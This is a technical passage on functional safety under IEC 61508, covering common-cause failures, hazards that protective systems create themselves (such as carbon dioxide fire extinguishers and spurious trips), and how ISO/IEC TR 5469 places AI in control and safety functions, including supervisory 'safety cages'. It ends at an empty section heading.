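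### Independence and common causes

The reactor calculation is valid only if runaways and trip failures are independent, which they are not if the controller and trip share a sensor. The tolerable rate allows one runaway in 500 to go unprotected. If one runaway in 500 has a cause that also disables the trip, those cases alone reach the tolerable rate, and making the trip itself more reliable would not reduce them.

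Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) gives a method for estimating how much common-cause hardware failures add to the probability of failure. IEC 61511, the IEC's standard for the process industry, has separate clauses on preventing common-cause failures and on using the ordinary control system as a layer of protection.

The SIL of two combined trips can depend heavily on how many failures they share, so the claim Redmill once heard about IEC 61508, that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", is not always true. Take two trips that each fail on five demands in a thousand. If they were independent, both would fail on 2.5 demands in 100,000, which is in the SIL 4 range. If 5% of each trip's failures also disabled the other, both would fail on about 2.7 demands in 10,000, which is SIL 3. If the share were 25%, both would fail on about 1.3 in 1,000, which is still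 SIL 2. If both trips contained the same programming mistake, the second might add no protection when that mistake mattered, and a hardware calculation would not show this.

Redmill traces the saying to a different standard, the UK's Defence Standard 00-56. It allowed developers to build a SIL 4 function from two independent SIL 3 components, with a SIL 4 part to combine them, but only under strict conditions on independence. He calls the rule dangerous without those conditions.

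Independence also matters inside a single safety-related system. Suppose one electronic unit carries out a SIL 2 function that shuts the reactor's feed valve and a SIL 1 function that floods its cooling jacket. If the designers cannot show that a fault in the cooling function will leave the feed function working, clause 7.6.2.10 requires them to treat both as SIL 2. Fowler would apply the same reasoning to separate systems that serve one overall safety function, though he acknowledges that the clause does not go that far. He argues that in phase 5 the team does not yet know what technology the systems will use, so it can hardly show that they are independent.

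### When control is what keeps the equipment safe

At the reactor, the controller makes the product and the trip prevents the burst. Control and protection are harder to separate on a railway. Fowler lists railway signalling and air traffic control as examples of EUC control systems, with the movement of trains or aircraft as the EUC. These systems direct traffic where its operators want it to go, which fits the definition. But operators also want trains to arrive without colliding, and keeping them apart is a large part of signalling's purpose. Fowler therefore allows that a control system that contributes significantly to safety could count as a safety-related system in its own right.

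The limit on the failure rate that a team can claim for an ordinary control system often determines whether the team must designate it as safety-related. Suppose a signal that wrongly shows clear always leads to a collision, and society tolerates one such collision in 10,000 years on a particular line. The signalling may show a false clear no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is in the SIL 3 range. If the team leaves the signalling as an ordinary control system, it cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour. It therefore has to designate the signalling as safety-related unless some other measure reduces the risk by a factor of nearly 900.

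Continuous mode makes this calculation possible. The signalling protects trains all day, so there are no separate demands and no meaningful probability of failure on demand. The team converts the tolerable rate of collisions into a limit on dangerous failures per hour and doesn't have to estimate how many collisions there would be without signals.

The arithmetic works, but here the dangerous failure of the safety function is also the event that starts the accident. A broken reactor trip does no harm until the pressure runs away for some other reason, whereas a false clear signal sends a train into danger by itself. The signalling system is therefore both the source of risk and the protection against it.

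Engineers can partly restore the division between control and protection by adding another layer. A device that automatically brakes a train after it passes a red signal is separate protection against a driver's mistake, and each such mistake is a demand on the device. It doesn't protect against a signal that wrongly shows clear, because it brakes the train only after a red signal.

Machinery is similar to railways in this respect. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the current edition of IEC 62061, covers control systems that carry out safety functions on machines, and its main requirements are for high-demand and continuous mode. Railway engineers have their own European standards, EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129. According to a foreword in the Slovenian edition of Part 1, published by SIST (2007), EN 50126 and EN 50128 drew on early drafts of IEC 61508.

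In air traffic control, the length of a failure matters as well as the failure rate. When railway signalling fails, the signals can turn red and the trains can stop, but aircraft have to keep flying. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing after a momentary loss of power. Rebooting and recalibrating it took about an hour, during which the radar and backup systems were also out of action and controllers could talk to pilots only over an antiquated radio system. On the hourly scale this counts as one failure, the same as a ten-second interruption, so the team has to specify the recovery time separately.

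## What becomes of hazards that the protective system creates itself?

Protective systems can cause accidents of their own. A valve can slam shut on a technician's hand, and a gas that puts out fires can suffocate the people in the room. The calculations so far leave out such accidents because they assume that protection either works or does nothing. If the reactor's trip fails, for example, they treat the vessel as only as dangerous as it would be without a trip.

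### What the scope clause excludes

The scope statement in clause 1.2 of Part 1 excludes "hazards arising from the E/E/PE equipment itself (for example electric shock)", where E/E/PE stands for electrical, electronic and programmable electronic. If a technician touches a live terminal in the trip's cabinet, the injury is a matter for electrical safety rules. The exclusion is sensible because the shock has nothing to do with the trip's purpose, and the same terminal would be just as dangerous in a cabinet that controlled the office lighting.

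An injury caused by a valve closing on somebody's hand is harder to classify. The valve belongs to the safety-related system, so the injury arguably arises from the equipment itself and is out of scope. However, the valve causes the injury by carrying out the safety function, which is the subject of the standard.

The 1998 wording was less helpful here because it contrasted hazards of the equipment itself, such as electric shock, with hazards caused by failures of the safety functions. An injury from a closure that the trip was supposed to make fits neither category. The present clause no longer suggests that harm must come from a failure, but it does not mention harm from a working function either. The exclusion is best read as covering only hazards unrelated to the function, because a team that ignored the risk of crushed hands could hardly claim to have made the reactor safe.

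### Why a spurious trip counts as a safe failure

*Functional Safety Terminology*, from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, reproduces IEC's definition of a safe failure. A failure is safe if it causes, or makes more likely, a spurious operation of the safety function that puts the equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. For example, the reactor's trip fails safely when a loss of power closes the feed valve even though the pressure is normal.

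IEC can call this failure safe because it defines each safety function in relation to one specific hazardous event. The trip exists to prevent the vessel from bursting, and the feed cannot burst it while the feed valve is shut. The word "safe" therefore refers only to the burst, and the failure could still injure a technician whose hand is in the valve. *Safe vs Dangerous*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, similarly explains that engineers can't classify a component's failure until they know what the safety function is meant to achieve.

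Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* attributes an older pair of definitions to Part 4. Under these, a failure is dangerous if it could put the safety-related system in a dangerous state or prevent it from performing its function, and safe if it could do neither. A team could have argued that a valve slamming shut without warning was in a dangerous state, which would make the failure dangerous. The newer definition makes this argument harder because it treats failures that cause spurious operation as safe.

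Even the newer definition requires the spurious operation to lead to a safe state. If a sudden closure left the reactor in a condition that could injure people in some other way, the failure would not clearly be safe, but it would not clearly be dangerous either, because the trip would still have prevented a burst. The functional safety consultancy exida notes in *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* that IEC recognises more than these two kinds of failure, but finds that the definitions "lack clarity".

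The label also affects the design. Engineers calculate a safe failure fraction, which Schneider Electric gives as the rate of safe failures divided by the rate of all failures. The full formula also counts dangerous failures that the system detects itself along with the safe ones. The fraction helps determine how many hardware faults a part of the system must survive, and a high fraction can reduce the duplicate hardware required.

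Suppose the reactor's trip has 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour and the same number of safe ones, giving a safe failure fraction of 50%. A redesign makes safe failures nine times as frequent and leaves the dangerous failure rate unchanged. The fraction rises to 90%, although the new trip is no better at preventing a burst and now closes spuriously about once in 32 years instead of once in 285.

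### Loss and corruption

Fowler distinguishes two ways in which a failing safety function can affect risk. Loss means that the function does not act, so people lose some of the risk reduction it was supposed to provide. Corruption means that it acts at the wrong time, under the wrong conditions or in the wrong way. Fowler treats corruption as a new source of risk, unrelated to the EUC risk. He combines the two in an equation:

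δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

Here δR(act) is the actual risk reduction, and δR(max) is the reduction the protection would achieve if it never failed. Corruption takes away δR(c) and loss takes away δR(l).

Fowler's pedestrian crossing shows why the distinction between loss and corruption matters. If the signals go dark (loss), pedestrians and drivers have to watch out for each other, as they did before the council installed the crossing. If the signals show "go" to both at once (corruption), a pedestrian may step into the road while a driver keeps going, because both have a green signal. This can make the road more dangerous than it was with no signals, so Fowler's requirements for the crossing forbid this combination under any circumstances.

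The crossing can also be ineffective without breaking down, like a reactor trip whose valve closes too slowly. If the green phase is too short for an elderly pedestrian, the pedestrian is still in the road when the traffic starts. This reduces δR(max). Fowler assumes that even failure-free protection leaves some risk, because there will always be situations it can't fully deal with. He calls this remaining risk the minimum achievable risk.

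His fault tree arranges the same ideas as two routes to an accident. On one route, the equipment's own hazard occurs and the safety function does not prevent harm, either because it fails to operate or because it operates without being effective. On the other, the function operates corruptly and nothing prevents the consequences. For a low-demand function with small failure probabilities, the tree amounts to:

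accident rate ≈ *H* × (*P*F + *P*NE) + *R*C × *P*CU

*H* is how often the equipment's hazard occurs, *P*F is the probability that the function fails to operate, and *P*NE is the probability that it operates but is ineffective. *R*C is the rate of corrupt operation, and *P*CU is the probability that nothing prevents the resulting harm. At the crossing, *P*CU would be low if drivers usually noticed the pedestrian and braked in time. Fowler leaves pure luck out of the tree but thinks it matters more in aviation than on roads or railways, because two aircraft can miss each other in three dimensions.

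Setting *P*F and *R*C to zero gives the minimum achievable risk, *H* × *P*NE. Setting *P*F to 1 and removing the corruption term gives the EUC risk. A team that then calculates only the required *P*F has no step that restores the corruption term, so hazards created by the protection are left out of the analysis.

Fowler bases his criticism of transport practice on this equation. A team that studies only failures can work out how far the real risk exceeds the minimum achievable risk, but not the minimum itself. A study showing that the crossing's signals almost never fail would not reveal that the green phase was too short. His examples include Eurocontrol's method for air traffic management and the 1999 European railway standard, and he calls some of these practices "wholly inadequate".

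The logic is sound, but the evidence about practice comes from his earlier 2015 paper, and in 2022 he deliberately leaves the comparison to his readers. His criticism also concerns a different omission from the one at the reactor. An analyst who studied every failure of the crossing should find the double green signal, because it is a failure, but would miss the short green phase. An engineer who calculates only the SIL target for a trip leaves out spurious closures and the injuries they cause.

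### A trip that meets its target but leaves too much risk

Suppose the reactor's trip exactly meets its SIL 2 target and misses two runaways in a thousand. If a runaway occurs once every ten years, the missed runaways alone use up the tolerable rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ injury accidents a year.

Suppose the trip also closes the valve spuriously 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. When the pressure does rise out of control, an alarm sounds and staff keep clear of the valve, but a spurious closure comes without warning, and one in 500 injures somebody.

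| Cause of injury | Calculation | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| The trip misses a runaway | 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The trip closes spuriously | 0.05 × 1/500 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The trip meets its SIL 2 target, but the reactor's risk is still 50% above the tolerable level. In Fowler's equation, the maximum risk reduction is 0.1 accidents a year. Subtracting 10⁻⁴ for corruption and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for loss leaves an actual reduction of 0.0997, which is less than the 0.0998 the owner needs.

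The owner could buy a more reliable trip. One that missed only one runaway in a thousand would bring the total down to 2 × 10⁻⁴, as long as it did not cause more spurious closures. This condition can be hard to meet. If the owner instead added a second, independent trip with its own valve, either trip could stop the gas. Only four runaways in a million would get past both, which makes bursts negligible. But spurious closures would double and cause 2 × 10⁻⁴ injuries a year, so the total would still be very slightly above the limit, and almost all the remaining injuries would come from the protection. Designers often use three sensors and close the valve only if two of them agree, which reduces both missed runaways and false alarms from a single sensor. This arrangement does not prevent spurious closures caused by a failure of the valve's own power supply.

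A team should weight the injuries by severity before adding the two figures, because a burst vessel might kill several people while a valve might break a finger. Instead of adding them, a team might set a separate limit for each hazardous event, since the IEC ties the EUC risk to a specific harmful event, and accept both 2 × 10⁻⁴ for bursts and 10⁻⁴ for the valve. That is legitimate if the tolerable figure was meant for bursts alone. If it was meant to limit the danger to somebody who works beside the reactor, the team has to add the two, because the worker is exposed to both.

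Fowler suggests including spurious operation in the target itself by redefining *P*F as a single measure of loss, ineffectiveness and corruption. He says this is what IEC means by the target failure measure. On his reading, the reactor has 3 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year from 0.1 runaways a year, or three accidents per thousand runaways. The target is two per thousand, so the team would discover the problem.

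However, this does not match the definition he reproduces in his own appendix, where the target failure measure is a probability of "dangerous mode failures", because IEC classes spurious operation as a safe failure. The mathematics is also a problem, because spurious closures happen between runaways and do not depend on how many runaways there are. If the same trip were fitted to a calmer reactor whose pressure ran away once in a hundred years, missed runaways would cause 2 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year and spurious closures would still cause 10⁻⁴. The combined figure would be 12 accidents per thousand runaways, which would put the unchanged trip one level lower, in the SIL 1 range. A separate limit on how often the trip may close spuriously would be clearer.

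### Protection that harms when it works

So far, only spurious closures have injured anyone. Suppose instead that the gas in the feed line surges whenever the valve shuts, and that one surge in 500 bursts a coupling and injures a worker. Correct closures are then as dangerous as spurious ones. The trip shuts the valve in almost all of the 0.1 runaways a year, which adds 2 × 10⁻⁴ injuries a year and brings the total to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

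The trip is worth having, since it cuts accidents by a factor of 200. But even a perfect trip, one that never missed a runaway and never closed without cause, would by itself account for all of the tolerable risk, so better reliability cannot solve the problem. Fowler's equation can accommodate this as a lower δR(max), although he explains the minimum achievable risk only in terms of hazards that the protection can't fully deal with, not harm it does while dealing with them.

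Carbon dioxide fire-extinguishing systems are an example of protection that creates its own hazard. They flood closed spaces, such as ships' engine rooms, paint stores and electrical rooms, with the gas. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000), designers need a concentration of at least 34% to put out a fire this way. People who breathe more than 17% can lose consciousness and die within a minute. No setting of the system would therefore extinguish the fire and leave the air breathable.

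EPA found records of 62 incidents, in which 119 people died and 152 were hurt. Of these, 51 incidents with 72 deaths had happened since 1975. Its table of known causes lists 35 incidents, which divide as follows:

| Circumstances of the discharge | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Accidental, during maintenance of the system or near it | 17 |
| Intentional, in a fire | 5 |
| Intentional or accidental, during testing or training | 4 |
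| False alarm | 3 |
| Accidental, in a fire | 2 |
| Faulty installation or component | 2 |
| Operator error | 2 |

EPA heads the table as covering the years after 1975, although one of the intentional discharges in a fire dates from 1966.

Those five intentional discharges come closest to cases where a protective system harms people while working as specified. In September 1991, employees were in an oil filtration building at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, when the carbon dioxide system discharged in response to a fire. EPA records one death and two injuries. The system did what the owner had installed it to do, although the rules also expect people to get out before the gas is released.

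Gas discharges on a false alarm are spurious operation in the ordinary sense. In 1996, one such discharge on a power-generating barge in New York killed a worker who was probably trying to reset a valve. If fire is the only hazard considered, a release of gas with no fire burning would be a safe failure under IEC's definition.

The largest group of these accidents happens during maintenance. On a US Navy supply ship, a worker repairing an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the activation valve. In 1992, three sailors on the USS *Sumter* were servicing the system in a paint locker when it discharged, killing two of them. They had skipped three of the four preliminary steps on their maintenance card. People hurt in accidents like the one on the *Sumter* were in danger only because the protective system existed and needed maintenance. WorkBoat's *Coast Guard issues safety alert engine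 room C02 systems* reports that accidental releases have also put US Coast Guard inspectors at risk.

Authorities usually record a death during a fire as a fire death, whatever gas was in the room, so EPA's figures probably undercount deaths from correct discharges. EPA also left out discharges that hurt nobody, which must be far more common. One aluminium company averaged about 600 discharges a year. The record doesn't include the total number of discharges or the number of people the systems saved from fire, so nobody can use it to calculate whether carbon dioxide reduces risk overall. The record also isn't evidence against IEC 61508, because the incidents go back to the 1940s and IEC published the first parts of the standard only in 1998.

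The number of deaths also depends on what counts as harm from the protection. *Examining the Risks of Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a 1998 conference paper by Skaggs on the same review, gives 146 deaths, including 43 people killed in an aircraft crash shortly after the carbon dioxide system in the forward cargo compartment discharged. EPA's total for the years before 1975 is 43 lower, probably because EPA counted only deaths from the gas itself. A hazard analysis should include the crash deaths, since the discharge was judged to have caused the crash.

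Carbon dioxide released to prevent a fire can also start one, because the rushing gas can build up static electricity and a spark can ignite flammable vapour. Canadian Biomass Magazine describes a 1954 explosion in an underground US Air Force fuel tank that killed 37 people and has been attributed to this effect. EPA's figures do not include it, since every category for the years before 1975 has fewer than 37 deaths.

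### Repeating the analysis with the protection included

The standard addresses hazards created by the protective system mainly through further hazard analysis, which can become necessary after a later decision, such as the choice of protection. For example, a team might study a room with a halon system that is later replaced with carbon dioxide. EPA considers halon safer than carbon dioxide at the concentrations used against fire, so the team could not assume that its conclusions still held after the change.

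In the repeated analysis, the team can treat the extinguishing system as part of the equipment that poses the risk. The hazard is the stored gas, and the hazardous event is a discharge while somebody is inside. The team can then specify a second safety function for that event, such as sounding an alarm and holding back the gas until people have left.

Suppose the system discharges 0.04 times a year for any reason, and somebody is in the room a quarter of the time. People would then be inside during 0.01 discharges a year. If society tolerates 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year from the gas and every unprotected exposure is fatal, the alarm and delay may fail in at most one in 50 of these discharges, which is a SIL 1 target. Real fires and false alarms count equally because every discharge is a demand on the alarm and delay. A detector fault that causes a false discharge therefore places a demand on the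 function that protects people from the gas, even though it counts as a safe failure for the fire-extinguishing function.

Much of the objection to the standard on this point can be answered in the standard's own terms. Fowler suggests dealing with hazards that the protective system creates in phase 9, when the team writes the detailed requirements for each safety-related system. The team has to describe how the system should behave when it fails, and Fowler would also have them set maximum rates for the various failures. He adds that the protection must be designed to provide more than the necessary risk reduction, to leave a margin for loss and corruption.

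IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, is more specific. It requires the team to state a maximum rate of spurious trips for each safety function, and to identify process states that are safe individually but hazardous together. For example, four reactors might share one gas supply. Shutting one feed valve is safe, but if a power cut shuts all four at once, the gas has nowhere to go and may overload the supply line. Analysing each trip separately would not reveal this hazard. Setting a limit on spurious trips would also reveal the problem with the reactor's valve, provided the team based the limit on injuries as well as lost production. A limit based only on lost production could easily be too high.

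The quality of the result depends on whether the team recognises the hazard. The first analysis doesn't prompt anyone to look for it, and IEC 61508 relies on the team to notice that a later choice has changed the basis of that analysis. The danger of carbon dioxide is well known, but a pressure surge that occurs only when a particular valve closes at full flow is much easier to miss. Some other methods of hazard analysis avoid this dependence by requiring the team to consider what harm each control action could do when given, as well as when withheld.

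Carbon dioxide fire-extinguishing systems also show that safeguards against a protective system's own hazards have limits. The US fire code for these systems calls for alarms and time delays before a discharge, and US Coast Guard rules require a delay of at least 20 seconds for larger systems on passenger ships. EPA thought such workplace rules would probably protect people adequately only in a planned discharge, though it admitted this was speculative. A worker who steps on a valve may release the gas without triggering the detectors that start the alarm. Large marine systems partly solve this by using the gas to power the alarm and by making it fill a chamber before it can reach the engine room.

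Each of these measures makes the extinguisher a little worse at fighting fires. A 20-second delay lets the fire grow for another 20 seconds. A lock-out, which prevents any discharge during maintenance, leaves the room unprotected until someone removes it, which they may forget to do. In Fowler's terms, the owner accepts more loss to reduce corruption. The exchange is usually worthwhile, but the team has to calculate both the added risk from fire and the reduced risk to people from the discharge, and a SIL for the fire-extinguishing function covers only the first.

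Better management may prevent as many accidents as better equipment. Carbon dioxide systems are common in Germany, yet EPA found only one accident there that happened when there was no fire. EPA suggests that certified installers, independent approval and yearly inspections may explain the low number. The comparison is weak because it depends on how completely German sources recorded accidents, but it is consistent with the large share of American accidents that involved maintenance and skipped procedures.

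Repeating the analysis does not remove the conflict when people are trapped in a burning room and the only available protection is a lethal gas. Skaggs notes that the accident figures leave out people who died in fires because others withheld the carbon dioxide, knowing it would kill those trapped inside.

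## Where do the standards on AI and functional safety put the AI?

The reactor's owner could use AI to run the reactor, to decide when to shut it down, or to help engineers write the shutdown program. The main guidance on all three uses is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), written by a subcommittee on AI that IEC runs jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is a technical report (TR), which informs readers but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an unaltered national edition.

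The committee notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. It copies its definitions of the EUC, hazard and safety function from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so the division between equipment and protection carries over to AI.

### Three places for the AI

The scope of TR 5469 covers three cases, and the AI has a different place in the EUC model in each.

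When AI is used in a safety function, it belongs to the safety-related system. At the reactor, a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) might read the pressure, temperature and flow, and shut the feed valve when the pattern resembles the start of a runaway. Missed runaways and spurious closures count as failures, as they do for any other trip, but the probability of failure is much harder to establish.

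When AI controls the equipment and a non-AI safety function guards it, the AI is part of the EUC control system. Its mistakes add to the EUC risk, just as an ordinary controller's do.

When engineers use AI to develop a safety function, the AI is part of neither the equipment under control nor the safety-related system, and it may not be in the plant. If it writes the wrong pressure limit into the trip's program and nobody notices, the trip has a systematic fault from its first day.

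The committee does not give these cases equal weight. Its overview of functional safety gives the focus as safety functions that use AI, either within the safety-related system or during development, which leaves out AI that controls dangerous equipment. The introduction likewise gives the purpose as helping developers apply AI "as part of safety functions". So the document is mainly about using AI to make equipment safer, and only secondarily about protecting people from AI.

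### Usage levels and technology classes

In clause 6.2, the committee offers an example of a scheme for classifying AI. The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A neural network shuts the feed valve. |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | An AI checks the trip's sensor for drift and informs technicians. |
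| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI writes the trip's shutdown logic. |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI writes the program that reports sensor drift. |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An AI controller changes how often the pressure runs away. |
| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, thanks to segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | An AI on a separate computer plans deliveries. |

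The technology class describes how well engineers can develop and review the AI. AI is Class I if they can do so with existing functional safety standards, for example because an engineer set the few parameters of a simple formula by hand. It is Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can find additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, and Class III if they can't find such methods. One AI can contain parts of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

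At levels A to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards and Class II technology needs suitable extra requirements. In 2024, the committee knew of no adequate methods for Class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. The committee allows the AI to keep learning while the plant is running only at this level.

A Class III controller has no accepted route into service at level C but faces no special obstacle at level D, so its developers have a strong incentive to argue that it belongs at level D.

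The reactor's AI controller shows why this boundary is hard to place. The trip works the same way with either controller. But if the AI lets the pressure run away once a year instead of once in ten years, a trip that fails to stop two runaways in a thousand allows 2 × 10⁻³ accidents a year, ten times the tolerable rate, so the owner would need a SIL 3 trip. The committee's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, so this controller appears to be level C.

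A team could still argue for level D if it had designed the trip for the highest demand rate the controller could cause, since nothing the AI did would then exceed what the trip was built for. The definition leaves room for this argument because it mentions control of the AI's behaviour as well as segregation. But the team would need evidence for that highest rate. It could not simply assume a very low rate, because IEC 61508 limits the reliability a team may claim for an ordinary controller.

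None of the six levels measures how much harm the AI could do. An AI that feeds a lethal gas into a process and an AI that plans deliveries could both be level D if the safety functions were sufficiently protected from them. The levels suit a committee deciding what a safety function requires, but a buyer would be wrong to read "level D" as "low-risk AI".

### A hydrogen forecast beside a conventional shutdown

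A system for refuelling ships with hydrogen is a test case for the definition of level D. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4% to 75%, and leaking gas can build up quickly in a ship's tank connection space. When sensors detect 4%, an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes adding an AI that forecasts the concentration, so that operators can act before the shutdown is triggered.

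In the first ten seconds after a sensor detects hydrogen, seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from 29 sensors, and the system averages their estimates. A second model then predicts how the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty for each prediction. If the concentration is approaching 4%, the system recommends measures such as slower refuelling or more ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them. Conventional logic triggers the shutdown automatically at 4%, whatever the AI predicts.

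Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D and describe this as their interpretation of TR 5469. They reason that the shutdown meets its required integrity without the AI, which only gives advice.

The AI is outside the safety function, but level D also requires it to have no impact on that function. The forecast is meant to prevent shutdowns, which lowers the demand rate, but a forecast that wrongly reassured operators could raise it. Both effects match the committee's example of level C. The committee also includes in level C any AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk, which nearly describes this system.

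TR 5469 gives some support to the other reading. It says in clause 8.2 that a simulation showing a human supervisor the likely outcomes of a decision could be level C or D. The hydrogen forecast is a similar aid. Level C fits the text as a whole better, and level D is defensible only if nobody relies on the forecast when setting the target for the shutdown.

An invented example shows why that condition matters. Suppose leaks would reach 4% once every two years without the forecast, and the shutdown fails on one in a thousand of those occasions. Uncontrolled releases then happen 5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year. If operators with the forecast prevent four out of five occasions, the rate falls to 10⁻⁴. Now suppose the owner uses the lower demand rate to justify a cheaper shutdown that fails on five occasions in a thousand. The rate returns to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the owner is depending on the AI for a fivefold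 reduction in risk. If the AI then stops giving useful warnings, the rate rises to 2.5 × 10⁻³. The AI would by then be performing part of a safety function, whatever level its designers had assigned it.

Operators can also start the shutdown by hand, and a reassuring forecast from the AI could lead them to wait. That delay is acceptable if the automatic shutdown meets the target on its own, as Flehmig and colleagues intend, but the owner could not also count manual activation as independent protection. The AI also receives copies of the readings from the shutdown's sensors. Copying the readings need not disturb the shutdown, but if those sensors read too low, the shutdown may fail to act while the forecast looks reassuring.

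The test results give operators another reason to be cautious. The second model's average error was 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen when the researchers supplied the true leak rate. Nobody knows that rate in a real leak. When the model used the AI's own estimate instead, the error rose to 2.5 points, which is large compared with a limit of 4%. The ranges meant to contain 95% of readings contained 99%, but they were almost 13 points wide on average. These averages include readings far above the limit, so they don't show how well the system performs near 4%. The data also came from an open-ended test channel and simulations of it, not from a ship.

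The forecast has no fixed place in the EUC model. An operator who slows the refuelling in response to the forecast is part of the control system. If the owner designates that response as protection and claims part of the risk reduction for it, the operator and the AI become part of a safety-related system, even though neither the software nor the operator's job has changed.

### Holding an AI controller within limits

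For an AI that controls equipment directly, the most relevant guidance in TR 5469 is about architecture. TR 5469 considers it better to build a system that stays safe when the AI fails than only to improve the AI. Engineers can add a monitor that switches to a simpler controller or cuts the power when it detects danger. They can also have several AI models vote.

Clause 10.2.3 describes a third option, a supervision function (sometimes called a safety cage) that restricts the AI to a safe range of actions. At the reactor, the AI would request a valve opening, and a non-AI function would calculate the largest safe opening at that moment and reduce any request above it. The AI remains in the EUC control system, and the cage is the safety function. The cage checks every command, whereas the trip acts only when the pressure reaches 15 bar. If the AI's requests exceeded the limit several times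 a day, the cage would operate in high-demand mode.

Choosing the limit is difficult. The committee warns that simple limits can restrict the AI so much that its behaviour just copies the limiter, and the owner gains nothing from using AI. A limit can also act too late, because most equipment takes time to respond. Suppose the cage replaces the reactor's trip, the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar a second, and the valve takes six seconds to close. The pressure could rise by 3 bar after the cage orders the valve shut, so the cage must give the order before the pressure reaches 17 bar to keep it below 20.

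The committee suggests barrier functions for such cases. This method from control theory calculates a set of conditions that the equipment cannot leave, even if the AI gives the worst command within stated bounds. The guarantee depends on those bounds being correct. If the reactor's pressure could in fact rise by 1 bar a second, it would reach 23 bar before the valve closed. The calculated sets also tend to be conservative and do not steer the equipment back towards safer conditions, so engineers often need a conventional controller that takes over near the edge of the set.

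A cage also requires someone to define what is unsafe in terms of quantities the system can measure, which is easy for pressure. The committee accepts in clause 8.2 that technical supervision is not feasible in some situations, such as highly complex decisions or a system that has learned new behaviour. A human supervisor is the usual alternative, but can add risks. In the committee's example, a driver does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot understand why the automated car is going so carefully, and takes over.

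### The second of three steps

The committee states that IEC 61508 recognises an order of priority for reducing risk:

1. inherently safe design;
2. guards and protective devices;
3. information for end users.

At the reactor, a gas supply that could never exceed 18 bar would be inherently safe design, the trip is a protective device, and a warning sign beside the valve is information. The order makes sense because a hazard that designers have removed can't cause harm even if the trip fails, while a sign helps only people who read and follow it.

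The committee places functional safety in the second step and says that TR 5469 provides no methodology for AI used in the other two. This omission matters little when the AI is part of a trip, since a trip is a protective device. It matters much more when the AI is the hazardous part, because inherently safe design would then mean changing the AI or what it can do. For example, the reactor's owner could fit a control valve too small to admit gas faster than the reaction consumes it, even when fully open. The owner could also choose a simpler controller, or let the AI advise on the feed without controlling it. Information for users would include telling operators which conditions were missing from the AI's training. TR 5469 has no method for choosing among these measures, although a team ought to consider the design changes before it specifies any protective device.

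The training methods in clause 10.3 could still improve an AI controller as well as an AI trip, because they make a neural network less sensitive to noise, hardware faults and manipulated inputs. But they make the AI more reliable, and a reliable controller can be dangerous. If its owner had trained it to maximise output, it might work as intended by holding the pressure just below the limit all day.

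The omission has a precedent, since IEC 61508 also leaves the methods for eliminating hazards to others. For a pressure vessel, chemists and vessel designers do this work and have long experience of it. For AI, the committee points to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's performance rather than by faults. A process plant with an AI controller would need something comparable, as would the users of general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

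### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can set requirements, unlike a technical report. They first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 they ended that project and registered Part 1 of a new series. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application.

The people responsible for IEC 61508 are also now more involved in the work. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group with members from the AI subcommittee and IEC's subcommittee on functional safety is writing the series. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described its direction in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025). He said some people think that risk reduction below SIL 1 needs little regulation. He was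 wary of developers who feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves well, and wanted them to manage requirements and configurations and to prove that the concept is valid. This would matter for advisory systems like the hydrogen forecast, which reduce risk without having a SIL.

ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026, although IEC's own programme lists 10 April. Flehmig and colleagues also refer to TS 22440 as a committee draft under development.

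The published scope keeps the three cases of TR 5469 with small changes. *Artificial intelligence*, the summary of Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, describes a non-AI safety function that protects "a system using AI technology", where TR 5469 had AI-controlled equipment. The new wording is broader and could include AI that does not operate a machine. DIN's scope for Part 2 has the same wording. Both parts are meant to be used with existing functional safety standards, so a team would presumably still define the EUC and search for its hazards under IEC 61508. On this wording, when an AI controls equipment, the new requirements would cover the safety function guarding it but not the design of the AI itself.

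## What happens to the split when the AI's own output is the hazard?

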